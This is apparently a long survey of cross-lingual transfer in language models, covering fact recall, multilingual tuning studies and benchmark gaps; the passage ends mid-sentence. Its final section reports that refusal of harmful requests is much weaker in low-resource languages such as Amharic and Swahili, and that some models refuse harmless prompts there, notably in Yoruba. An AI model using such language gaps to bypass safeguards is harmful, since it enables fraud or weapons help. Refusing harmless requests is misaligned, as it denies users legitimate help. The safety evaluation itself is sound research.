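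The last result shows that the model can use a German passage to answer a Korean question, but not that the fact was already stored in the model, because the passage contains the answer. Even the title can contain it, as "Tobias Meister" would for the question about Brad Pitt. Naming the language produces a smaller gain, but that gain is better evidence of stored knowledge because the word "German" gives very little information about who dubs whom.

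*ECLeKTic* deliberately uses obscure facts, but Llama 2 also makes mistakes on familiar ones. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 2,619 facts, such as the capitals of countries. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "Toronto" in Chinese, although the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers. On average, when the final answer was wrong, the right one was ahead until the last few layers, where the model switches to the language of the question. A model can also slip into English at this stage.

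To test this account, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear formula, fitted separately for each language. They fitted it on facts that the model already answered correctly, so it captured how a successful switch usually works. Llama 2's average accuracy across the languages rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. Tuning the model on 25 facts of each type in every language raised accuracy only to 72.3%, which fits Chirkova and Nikoulina's finding that translated tuning data did not improve accuracy.

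The improvement is good evidence that some of the right answers were already in the model. But errors fell by only about 16% (4.6 of 28.5 percentage points). The rest may have come from earlier layers, from facts that Llama 2 never learned, or from cases too complicated for a linear formula.

### The right answer, but less often

Newer models may fail in a milder way. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that a model often prefers the same answer in both languages but is less sure of it in one. They discuss the question of when Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992), which is based on a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. If the model is merely less confident in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should scatter around 1992, whereas they should be unrelated guesses if it cannot access the fact from Hebrew.

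They describe the model as giving each possible answer a score s, with the answer's probability proportional to e^(αs). A smaller α flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. For example, if 1992, 1990 and 1985 have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and α is 1 in Hindi and 0.5 in Hebrew, the model outputs 1992 about 84% of the time in Hindi but only 63% of the time in Hebrew. A single answer in Hebrew has a good chance of being wrong, but the most common of ten answers will probably be 1992.

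The researchers sampled ten responses per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their average meaning in the two languages. They found no real difference between the averages for about 90% of the *ECLeKTic* questions. This comparison is rather coarse, and answers can match across languages and still be wrong. On questions that ask for a year, where a program can compare the answers exactly, the answers in the two languages also matched more often when the model was more confident in the source language.

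One practical remedy is to add five translations of the question to the prompt, but the gains were smaller than one might expect from the 90%. GPT-5's overall success rose from 50.9% to 54.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.2% to 45.3%. DeepSeek-R1 gained more, from 23.7% to 35.7%. The method also requires good translations, which the dataset provides but a user would not normally have.

Names seem to cause much of the uncertainty. When the researchers kept the names in a question in their original spelling, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of the lost accuracy. This may be why a shared script helps. Still, the local spelling does not always need to be in a model's training data. Gemini answered correctly in almost every language when asked which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, although, of the languages the researchers checked, the place's name appears on the web only in Hindi,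 English and Korean.

This explanation fits Llama 2's invented sports rules less well. Chirkova and Nikoulina had their models choose the most likely token at every step, so random sampling did not cause the errors. If Llama 2 had merely assigned the right rules a lower probability in Russian, it should usually have produced them anyway. Its errors look more like the Toronto example, where a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. Piratla and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not hold for languages that are rare in the training data.

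### Facts that no language brings out

Even within one language, a model can store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when asked who played their first concert there.

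GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as "stored" after one success but as "known" only after four. The study did not compare languages, but if a change of wording can make a fact unavailable, a change of language probably can too. Reasoning before answering let the models recall 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, so it may also help across languages.

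Some facts seem to be missing even from recent models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares 23 models on questions about particular regions, in English and in the local language. It treats a fact as missing when the models as a group do no better than chance in both languages. These questions are concentrated in certain countries. On other questions, a model is right in only one of the two languages, often the one more closely connected to the fact, although poor translations could also cause this.

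More parallel text does not reliably fix the retrieval problem. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, used 60,000 facts in twelve languages to compare ways of making two 7-billion-parameter models more consistent. A little extra pretraining on parallel data slightly helped a largely monolingual model but made a multilingual one worse.

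## Aya models of 7 and 35 billion parameters given more non-English data

Translated examples did not make Llama 2's answers more accurate, but Chirkova and Nikoulina tested only one amount of translated data, on open-ended requests. Extra non-English data might help more with other tasks or base models. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data, the task and the model. Most of their experiments used the base models behind Aya 23, a family of multilingual models from the company Cohere. Three of the four authors had also worked on Aya 23.

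### Up to 5,000 examples per language

Every tuning set contained 10,000 English examples. The researchers added between 0 and 5,000 examples in each of four other languages (Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese), so the largest set had 30,000 examples, two-thirds of them non-English. They also tested the models in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which had no tuning examples. The tasks were following open-ended instructions, summarizing texts and solving mathematics problems. The researchers tuned models either on one task or on all three together.

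Because this design adds data instead of replacing it, some of the improvement may come from training on more examples. The largest mathematics set, for example, has three times as many problems as the English-only one.

The base models were already strongly multilingual. Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Aya 23*, list 23 pretraining languages, including all eight in this study. Cohere limited Aya 23 to these because new languages are hard to add after pretraining. So Arabic, Korean and Portuguese were unseen only in tuning, and the results say little about a language like Icelandic, which Llama 2 had barely encountered at all. (The smaller model is usually listed at 8 billion parameters. Without the stored vectors for its vocabulary it has 6.98 billion, which is probably why Shimabucoro and colleagues call it a 7B model.)

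### Mathematics needs more examples than summarization

After English-only tuning, the 7B model's average non-English score was about 85% of its English score in instruction following and 81% in summarization. With non-English examples, these figures were about 92% and 90%.

| Task | Gain relative to English (percentage points) | Examples per added language |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 6.8 | About 400, then little change |
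| Summarization | 8.7 | About 400, then little change |
| Mathematics | 22.7 | 5,000, the most tested |

The added data therefore closed nearly half of the gap in the first two tasks. But the ratio of non-English to English scores can also rise because the English score falls. If a model scores 80 in English and 68 in other languages, the ratio is 85%. It rises to 92% if the non-English score improves to 73.6, or if the English score drops to 73.9 and the non-English score stays the same. Developers need both scores to tell whether the extra data helped.

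Shimabucoro and colleagues say mathematics needs about 13 times as much data as the other tasks, a ratio that comes from dividing 5,000 examples per language by 400. Since 5,000 was the largest amount they tried, the true ratio could be higher. Mathematics gained the most in total but the least per example, at roughly half a point for every 100 examples in each language, compared with about two points for the other tasks.

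One likely reason is that to summarize, the model mostly needs to write well in a language it already knows, and a few hundred examples are enough to show it what a summary should look like. To solve a mathematics problem, it must also follow the exact wording and get several steps right, and a single misread quantity makes the answer wrong. The scores don't test this explanation directly, and the steeper requirement could also come from the extra practice at mathematics.

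Even 400 examples per language is far more than the three or four that improved PaLM 2 so much. The two results are compatible because PaLM 2's side-by-side score could level off well below English quality, whereas this study compares each model's performance in other languages with its own performance in English. The first few examples may have brought most of the benefit in Aya too, with the next few hundred adding smaller gains.

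### Larger gains for Llama 3.1

The researchers also tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which gained more from the non-English data than the 7B Aya model did. They attribute the larger gain to Llama's less multilingual pretraining, which left more for tuning to improve. This fits the usual pattern, since English-centric models tend to depend more on the languages they are tuned on.

However, Llama 3.1 was pretrained on a large amount of non-English text. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), about 8% of its roughly 15 trillion pretraining tokens were multilingual. That is some 1.2 trillion tokens, about thirty times as many as Meta could identify in Llama 2's data. If the explanation is right, the balance between English and other languages may matter as well as the amount of text. The added examples might mainly weaken Llama 3.1's preference for English, as the Spanish conversations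 may have done in Llama 2.

Comparing one Llama model with one Aya model of similar size is not enough to settle this, because the two differ in much more than their mix of languages. For instance, Cohere chose the text for building Aya's vocabulary so that the vocabulary would represent all the languages efficiently.

### Little to gain at 35 billion parameters

Adding non-English examples improved the 35B Aya model only slightly over English-only tuning. Translating thousands of examples may therefore not be worthwhile for a developer with a large multilingual base model, at least for these tasks and languages.

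Size alone cannot explain this, because the 70B Llama 2 was twice as large and still needed a second tuning language. The obvious difference is that Aya's pretraining covered every language in the test. The result may require both a large model and multilingual pretraining, but the study did not include a large English-centric model to separate their effects. The two Aya models may also differ in more than size, since the larger one comes from Cohere's Command R and may have had a different amount or mix of pretraining.

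A small gain is also ambiguous, because it could mean that English examples transferred unusually well or just that the base model started out good enough to leave little room for improvement. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) gives an example of the second possibility. After reinforcement learning on English mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more than a 7-billion-parameter one on a multilingual version of MATH500, a fairly standard test. On harder competition problems, the larger model ended up ahead. The size of the gain depended on the model's starting level and the test's difficulty, so it was a poor guide to which model transferred better.

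Dhaliwal and colleagues found that tuning on English alone is usually not enough for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They leave open whether this is also true of larger models.

### Arabic, Korean and Portuguese stay behind

When the researchers tuned on one task at a time, the models did worse in the three unseen languages than in the four seen ones, and more data did not close the gap. The gap was already there after English-only tuning, when none of the seven languages had any examples, so something other than the tuning data must have caused at least that part of it. The gap therefore isn't enough to show that transfer has a limit or that each language needs some examples of its own.

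How much the unseen languages improve over their own starting level is a better test of transfer than whether they close the gap with the seen languages. Suppose the seen languages start at 85% of the English score and the unseen ones at 80%, and tuning on more data raises them to 92% and 87%. The gap is still five points, but both groups have gained seven points, which would be excellent transfer. To close the gap, Spanish and Japanese examples would have to help Korean more than they help Spanish and Japanese.

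The original gap could come from pretraining, if Cohere's data contained less Arabic and Korean than Spanish or Chinese. It could also come from the mathematics test, because the researchers used Google Translate to produce the Arabic, Korean and Portuguese problems, whereas the standard multilingual test has human translations for the four seen languages. A mistranslated problem may have no correct solution, so a model would lose the point regardless of its ability. The human translations have errors too, so Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) used a corrected version in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*. Repeating the experiment with tuning examples in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese instead of the four seen languages would show how much of the gap comes from the languages themselves.

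Training the 35B model on several tasks together narrowed the gap between seen and unseen languages, which training on one task at a time had not done. This is more surprising than the persistent gap, since it means that either the unseen languages improved more than the seen ones or the seen ones had almost stopped improving.

We can only guess why the mixture of tasks should matter. A model that only ever summarizes can learn habits specific to summaries in the five tuning languages. If it has to summarize, answer questions and solve equations in all five, the habits that work for every task are general ones, which are the most likely to carry over to Korean. BLOOM's results also suggest this, since adding new kinds of task seems to have improved even its English. A small model may not have enough capacity to benefit, because the tasks compete for the same weights. Results from only two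 sizes of Aya model can't show where between 7 and 35 billion parameters the effect begins, or whether it would appear in another model family.

### Better transfer, or just a better model?

Larger models usually score higher in every language, including English, so a higher score in Korean does not by itself show better transfer from English. To try to separate transfer from overall ability, Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models on facts, mathematics and general knowledge. They found that a model's accuracy in its weaker languages was almost entirely predictable from its accuracy in the source language. The source language was English for two of the tests and varied by question in the third, *ECLeKTic*.

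Their alternative measure asks how well a model does in other languages on questions that are equally hard for it in the source language. They put each question to the model ten times in every language. If s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t the average share in the others, they find the number m that makes m × s the best prediction of t. With a best fit in the least-squares sense, this is

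m = Σ(s × t) / Σ(s²)

where the sums run over all questions. Take three questions with source scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and scores in other languages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Then m is 1.12 / 1.40, or 0.80. A question that the model gets right every time in the source language should come out right about eight times in ten elsewhere.

On *ECLeKTic*, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS answered 25.4% of questions correctly in the other languages, compared with 18.0% for the 20-billion-parameter version. The larger model had more factual knowledge, but about the same proportion of it carried over, since m was about 0.82 for both. Goldman and colleagues' transfer score still rose from 53.5 to 61 between the two models, so the rise they found with size in Qwen 2.5 may also partly reflect higher general accuracy.

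Gemma 3 shows the opposite distortion. Transfer improved with size across the family, even though the raw gap between English and other languages makes it look worse. On a multiple-choice test, that gap grew from 2.7 points for the 1-billion-parameter model to 6.4 for the 27-billion one, because the small model had few correct English answers to lose. On the adjusted measure, where 100 is perfect transfer, the larger model scored 77.2 and the smaller one 58.4. The improvement across the family was still slower than the raw scores suggest.

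The adjusted measure also has this problem. A model that guesses, with a 10% chance of being right in every language, has no gap between languages. But because ten tries give only a noisy estimate of s, the expected value of m is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.009), or about 0.53. Some of Gemma's apparent improvement on the multiple-choice test may therefore come from guessing less. The measure also does not isolate what any of these models learned from English instruction tuning, because they are finished models tested on what they can already do.

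### Why size might help

There is direct evidence that larger models represent different languages more similarly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages activated the same features for smallness and oppositeness each time. The proportion of features shared between a text and its translation was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

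If English tuning changes how a model uses such shared features, the change should carry over to Korean more easily in a model that has more of them. That would explain the 35B Aya result, but it is conjecture, because Anthropic compared two of its own models and did not test how tuning in one language affects another.

The 35B model may also have coped better with several tasks and languages at once because languages interfere with each other less in a larger model. Longpre and colleagues found this in pretraining, where a larger model only modestly increased the benefit for pairs of languages that helped each other but reduced the harm much more for pairs that interfered. Tuning is much shorter than pretraining, though, and may not cause the same interference.

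The benefit of size seems to shrink as models grow. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models transferred more knowledge about films and sports from one language to another, but the gains were smaller among the largest models. Knowledge about music transferred well at every size. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models trained to reason mainly in English solved more problems in other languages when allowed to reason for longer, but only if they had at least 3 billion parameters. At 14 billion, raising the reasoning limit from about 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points, while at 1.5 billion it made hardly any difference.

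## Qwen3 and Gemma 3 tuned in one to ten languages

The Aya experiments kept the same four added languages and varied the amount of data in each. In 2026, Dhaliwal and colleagues instead varied the number of languages from one to ten, with the same amount of data for each. Adding a second language usually improved accuracy in that language, in others and even in English, though part of the gain may come from the extra training.

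### 220 training runs

The researchers started from five base models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They tuned each model on 22 language mixtures for each of two tasks, for a total of 220 runs.

One task was school mathematics. The training data had the same 10,000 problems with worked solutions in every language, and the test was MGSM, a set of 250 problems with human translations. The other task was API calling, in which the model turns a request into a command for another program. For example, if a user wants a table for four on Friday, the model has to output the name of the booking function and arguments such as the day and party size. The output counts as correct only if the function and every argument match the reference exactly. Each language had about 3,000 training examples, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated from English. The 399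 test requests call for functions that are not in the training data.

English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili were used for both tuning and testing. French, German, Russian, Chinese and Thai were used only for tuning, and Telugu only for testing.

### Adding one language to English

The table compares models tuned on English and one other language (Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili) with models tuned on English alone. A bilingual model "wins" if it is more accurate than the English-only version of the same base model.

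| Test language | Median gain, API calling (points) | Median gain, mathematics (points) | Comparisons won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% (73.9–94.5) |
| Other non-English languages | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% (67.1–80.5) |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% (59.8–85.8) |

Some of these gains are only a few answers. The 1.6-point gain in mathematics is four problems out of 250, and the English gain in API calling is three or four requests out of 399. The evidence for adding a second language is therefore how often the bilingual models scored higher.

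The intervals make that evidence look stronger than it is. They treat the comparisons (40 in the first row, 160 in the second and 40 in the third) as independent, but every comparison is against one of the same ten English-only models. If one of those ten runs went badly by chance, the models compared with it could gain up to 16 wins in the second row alone.

### Up to ten languages, and Telugu

As the number of tuning languages grew, accuracy kept rising in the low-resource languages and leveled off in the high-resource ones. The one clear exception was the smallest Qwen3 model on API calling. Its accuracy peaked at four tuning languages for the high-resource group and five for the low-resource group, then fell slightly, perhaps because a model that small may not have the capacity to handle more languages.

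Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested whether tuning on many languages can make up for leaving out the user's language. For Spanish, they compared direct training, on English and Spanish, with tuning on four, six or nine languages other than Spanish. In Spanish and Japanese, the two largest models did at least as well with six or nine other languages as with direct training in all eight cases. In Bengali and Swahili, tuning on nine other languages was never better than direct training, but it was about as good in five of eight cases. Leaving English out of the larger mixtures caused no significant loss in English.

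"About as good" here means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a weak standard with only 250 problems. Two models with accuracies near 60% would have to differ by about nine points for the difference to be significant, unless the test accounted for both models answering the same problems. The nine-language mixture also had 90,000 mathematics examples, compared with 20,000 for the bilingual one.

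Telugu is the cleanest test of transfer, because it was in none of the mixtures and belongs to a different language family from all ten tuning languages. It accounts for 40 of the 160 comparisons in the table's second row. The bilingual models failed to win 41 of the 160, so they could have won none of the Telugu comparisons and still had the same overall win rate. Dhaliwal and colleagues conclude that transfer to distant, low-resource languages is limited, and they recommend collecting at least some tuning data in such languages.

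They also fitted a regression to the results of all the runs. With accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and L tuning languages, the number of languages contributes

0.053 × √(L/10)

Tuning in ten languages instead of one adds about 3.6 percentage points. Including the test language in the tuning data adds 8.9 points, and a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 30 points higher. For a developer, including the users' language matters more than the number of other languages.

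### More languages or more examples

Even with parallel data, each added language means more training. The models processed 512 examples per update and went through the data at most six times. The English-only API model was therefore updated about 35 times, and a bilingual one about 70 times. Dhaliwal and colleagues thought six passes were enough for training to converge, but 35 updates is very few, and more English training might have closed some of the gap. They leave comparisons with equal amounts of training to future work.

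The scoring of API calls may also favor bilingual models. Function and argument names stay in English in every language, but the values of some arguments are in the user's language. If a Spanish user asks for a reminder to buy milk, the reference answer might contain "comprar leche", and a model that writes "buy milk" gets no credit. A model can learn this convention from Spanish examples but not from English ones, and could then apply it in Japanese. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning which language to write in, as seems to have happened with Llama 2's chat responses.

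### Reinforcement learning on 1,000 English problems

*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* does include a comparison with equal amounts of data. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on 1,000 English mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward:

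R = 0.8 × correct answer + 0.1 × proper format + 0.1 × right language

A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions have the proper format and language, but only four are correct. The correct ones have a reward of 1 and the others 0.2, so their advantages are about 1.7 and −0.6. Training then makes the four correct solutions more likely and the other twelve less likely.

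The researchers next added translations of the same 1,000 problems, one language at a time, and tested the models on MATH500 in eleven languages. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% with English alone to 57.9% with Russian added and 59.5% with seven languages added, so Russian accounted for about 70% of the total gain. Adding Russian also raised the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu from 29.5% to 36.3%. English accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6% with all seven added, whereas adding a second language had usually improved English in the work on Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

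To separate the effect of language from the amount of data, they also trained models on more English problems.

| Training problems | English only (%) | English and translations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54.2 | – |
| 2,000 | 55.8 | 57.9 (with Russian) |
| 3,000 | 57.1 | 58.4 (with Russian and French) |

Doubling the English data produced 1.6 points of the 3.6-point gain, and using Russian in place of the extra English produced the other two. If anything, this comparison understates the benefit of Russian, because the extra English problems were new, while the Russian ones repeated problems the model already had in English. With 3,000 problems, the mixture's advantage fell to 1.3 points. The model answered each test question only once, with some randomness, so a difference that small could be chance.

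The test prompts normally told the model to respond in the language of the question. Without that instruction, the English-only model used the wrong language in 76% of its responses, but its accuracy rose to 57.8%. The model trained on English and Russian almost always used the right language, and its accuracy was 58.4%. So when the models could reason in any language, training on Russian problems barely improved accuracy. Its main benefit was that the model could work in the user's language without solving fewer problems.

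Training can start with a language other than English. A model trained on the Chinese version of the problems averaged 55.0%, and adding Russian raised the average to 58.1%.

The evidence for tuning in more than two languages is weaker when the total amount of data stays the same. Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, tuned Gemma 2 2B on 200,000 reading questions in two, three or four languages. Average accuracy was 74.4 to 75.7% with two languages, 71.8 to 74.8% with three and 73.5% with four. They did not tune a model on English alone. They also arranged the examples in blocks by language, which may have hurt the larger mixtures. When they mixed languages within each example, accuracy rose from about 76% with two languages to 78.1% with four.

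### When translated data makes a model worse

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own solutions, while ordinary instruction tuning trains it to imitate someone else's. Such imitation can harm a model that is already well trained. When the researchers tuned the same Qwen2.5 model to imitate solutions to the 1,000 English problems, its English accuracy rose by two points, but its average in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu fell from 27.4% to 22.1%.

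Imitating translated responses can be worse still. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) machine-translated 20,000 English examples, covering chat, code, mathematics and other subjects, into six languages. They started with EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model that was already instruction-tuned, and used LoRA to tune one copy on the English examples and one on each translated set. They tested the models on reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar.

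| Test language | Score before | Change after English data | Change after translated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | −1.2 | −5.3 |
| German | 47.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| French | 52.2 | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Italian | 54.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | −1.6 | −3.9 |

Tuning on translated data gave lower scores than tuning on English data in every language except French, though the difference in German was negligible. On average, scores fell by 3.6 points with translated data and 1.8 with English. Tuning on all the languages together, including English, used more examples but gave lower scores than either in all six languages.

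The researchers' other experiments suggest that translation errors are only part of the problem. In one, EuroLLM wrote 64 responses to each prompt and was trained on the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. The average loss shrank to 0.2 points with English prompts and 0.9 with translated ones, so much of the damage evidently came from imitating responses unlike the model's own. But translated prompts still did worse than English ones in five of the six languages, even though the responses were no longer translations.

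The pattern changed when Zhang and colleagues trained the model to prefer its best response over a clearly worse one. Translated prompts did better than English ones in four of the six languages, though only Italian gained much. They suggest that this method tolerates bad translations because it depends on the difference between two responses, which can remain even if a clumsy prompt makes both worse.

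### How much English tuning leaves to improve

These results conflict less once we consider how much each model still had to learn. The small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were base models, and the tests measured the same task as the tuning data, so they had a lot to learn from examples in a second language. EuroLLM could already follow instructions in all six languages, and its tests covered general abilities, so new examples could more easily disrupt abilities it already had. The 35-billion-parameter Aya model was also a base model, but English examples alone brought it close to the level it reached with multilingual data.

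On this account, the benefit of non-English data depends on the gap that remains after English tuning. This gap tends to be smaller in larger models, but it can still be large. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied 25 models of 26 to 57 billion parameters that choose among fixed options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 27B were 13.6 to 17.8 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. The other 17, most of them built on Gemma 4 31B, lost only 2.9 to 5.7 points. In German and Spanish, the average loss was at most 2.2 points for every base model.

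Du and colleagues then ran 81 tuning experiments on base models of 27 to 31 billion parameters. What the models learned from English examples carried over to Tamil. Examples in the test language helped mainly where the loss was large, and returns diminished beyond about 2,000 examples. Neither more data nor full fine-tuning closed the gap. These results support the explanation based on the remaining gap, but only for multiple-choice decisions.

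### Low-resource languages in released models

Developers now often tune their models on many languages before release, so tests of released models do not measure transfer from English. They do show how large the gap between English and other languages still is for users. The most direct tests use instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word ten times or putting the whole answer in quotation marks.

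Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, adapted 541 such instructions to 30 languages. They changed those that made no sense in translation, such as a request for capital letters in Chinese. These are some of the scores for models released in 2024:

| Model | English | Nepali | Kazakh | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 80.2 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 59.1 |
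| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.7 | 72.2 | 59.0 | 27.6 |

Zeng and colleagues describe a gap of 25 to 35 points between high- and low-resource languages, even for the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows a gap of that size in Yoruba, but it scored only 10 to 15 points below its English result in Nepali and Kazakh, so performance varies widely among low-resource languages.

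*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested models including finished versions of the families that Dhaliwal and colleagues tuned. It used the same 321 prompts in each of 14 South Asian languages. A response counted only if it met every requirement in the prompt.

| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) | Bengali (%) | Telugu (%) | Sanskrit (%) | Average of 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
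| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 44.9 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 44.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 74.1 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.5 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B score almost the same in English, but Gemma scores nearly twice as high in Telugu. A small model's English score is a weak predictor of its scores in other languages. The largest commercial models have much smaller gaps, about five to six points on average.

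The models followed requests about format well, as Llama 2 had in Russian. They were also good at avoiding a forbidden word, but much worse at including a required one. They also did poorly when a prompt in another language asked for a response in English. Even with Hindi prompts, scores on these requests were 28 points lower than with English prompts, compared with 11 to 16 points lower for other kinds of request.

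The way a test is translated can widen or narrow the gap. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points lower on machine-translated instructions than on the adapted ones. But Du and colleagues found that translation by a language model can make a test too easy. On XNLI, their 25 models averaged 81.2% with human translations and 87.1% with a language model's translations of the same items, compared with 91.2% in English.

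The gap also persists when models work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares agents in English and ten other languages. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.7% in English and 73.6% on average in the other languages. GPT-5.4 scored 68.4% and 58.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.2% and 53.4%. Translation problems may account for some of the difference of roughly nine or ten points.

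## Refusal of harmful requests in 23 languages

Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This behavior carries over fully only if a model declines the same requests in Amharic as in English and still answers harmless ones in Amharic. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that safeguards are generally weaker and easier to get around in low-resource languages.

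Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured how refusal of harmful requests differs across 23 languages in three released chat models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and looked for the cause inside the models. They did not control which languages the developers used for safety training, which may have included languages other than English, so the results show how unevenly refusal works across languages but not exactly how much of it transferred from English.

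### Refusal rates in three models

Aziz and colleagues grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The ten high-resource languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, each have more than 1%. Seven medium-resource languages, including Hindi and Korean, have between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, below 0.1%, are Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The test used the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in every language, mostly machine-translated from English. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines.

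| Model | Harmful refusal, high-resource (%) | Harmful refusal, medium-resource (%) | Harmful refusal, low-resource (%) | Harmless refusal, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

Refusal rates vary widely between models. In Swahili, Gemma declined 86.2% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen declined only 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen declined 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether the prompt was harmful.

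Refusal of harmless prompts rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to nearly 10% in low-resource ones. Much of the rise comes from Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless prompts, close to its 43.5% rate for harmful ones. Without Yoruba, the low-resource average for harmless prompts is 6.5%.

### What the judge counted as a refusal

GPT-4o-mini classified each response as a refusal or not. The researchers checked 600 of its classifications of low-resource responses by hand, with the help of machine translations, and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted a refusal and the researchers had not. The true refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably a little lower than the table shows.

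A second judge, Qwen3Guard, gave similar results in the four low-resource languages where the researchers tried it. Each model's average refusal rate on harmful prompts changed by less than four points. The judges disagreed far more about some other languages. In Korean, GPT-4o-mini counted 50.5% of Llama's responses to harmful prompts as refusals, while a third judge, PolyGuard, counted 95.6%. Llama's average for medium-resource languages is therefore much less certain than its average for low-resource languages. PolyGuard could not check the low-resource average because it does not cover those languages.

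A response that is not a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. The judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and models often write nonsense in languages they barely know, as Llama 2 did in Icelandic. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, counted harmful responses directly, using a partly overlapping set of prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. In Swahili, 48.6% of Llama 3.1's responses and 5.2% of Gemma 2's were harmful, compared with 1.5% and 1.0% in English. Aziz and colleagues found that the same two models failed to decline 61.4% and 13.8% of harmful Swahili prompts. Some of those non-refusals were therefore probably useless rather than harmful, but useless answers don't explain the whole gap between languages, at least for Llama.

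### A direction for harmfulness

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have no internal information that the request is harmful, or it may have that information but fail to refuse. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues examined h(x), the vector that one of the model's middle layers computes at the last token of a prompt x.

They averaged these vectors over harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages to get μ_H, and over harmless ones to get μ_N. The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the harmfulness direction:

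v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A prompt's harmfulness score is its projection onto this direction:

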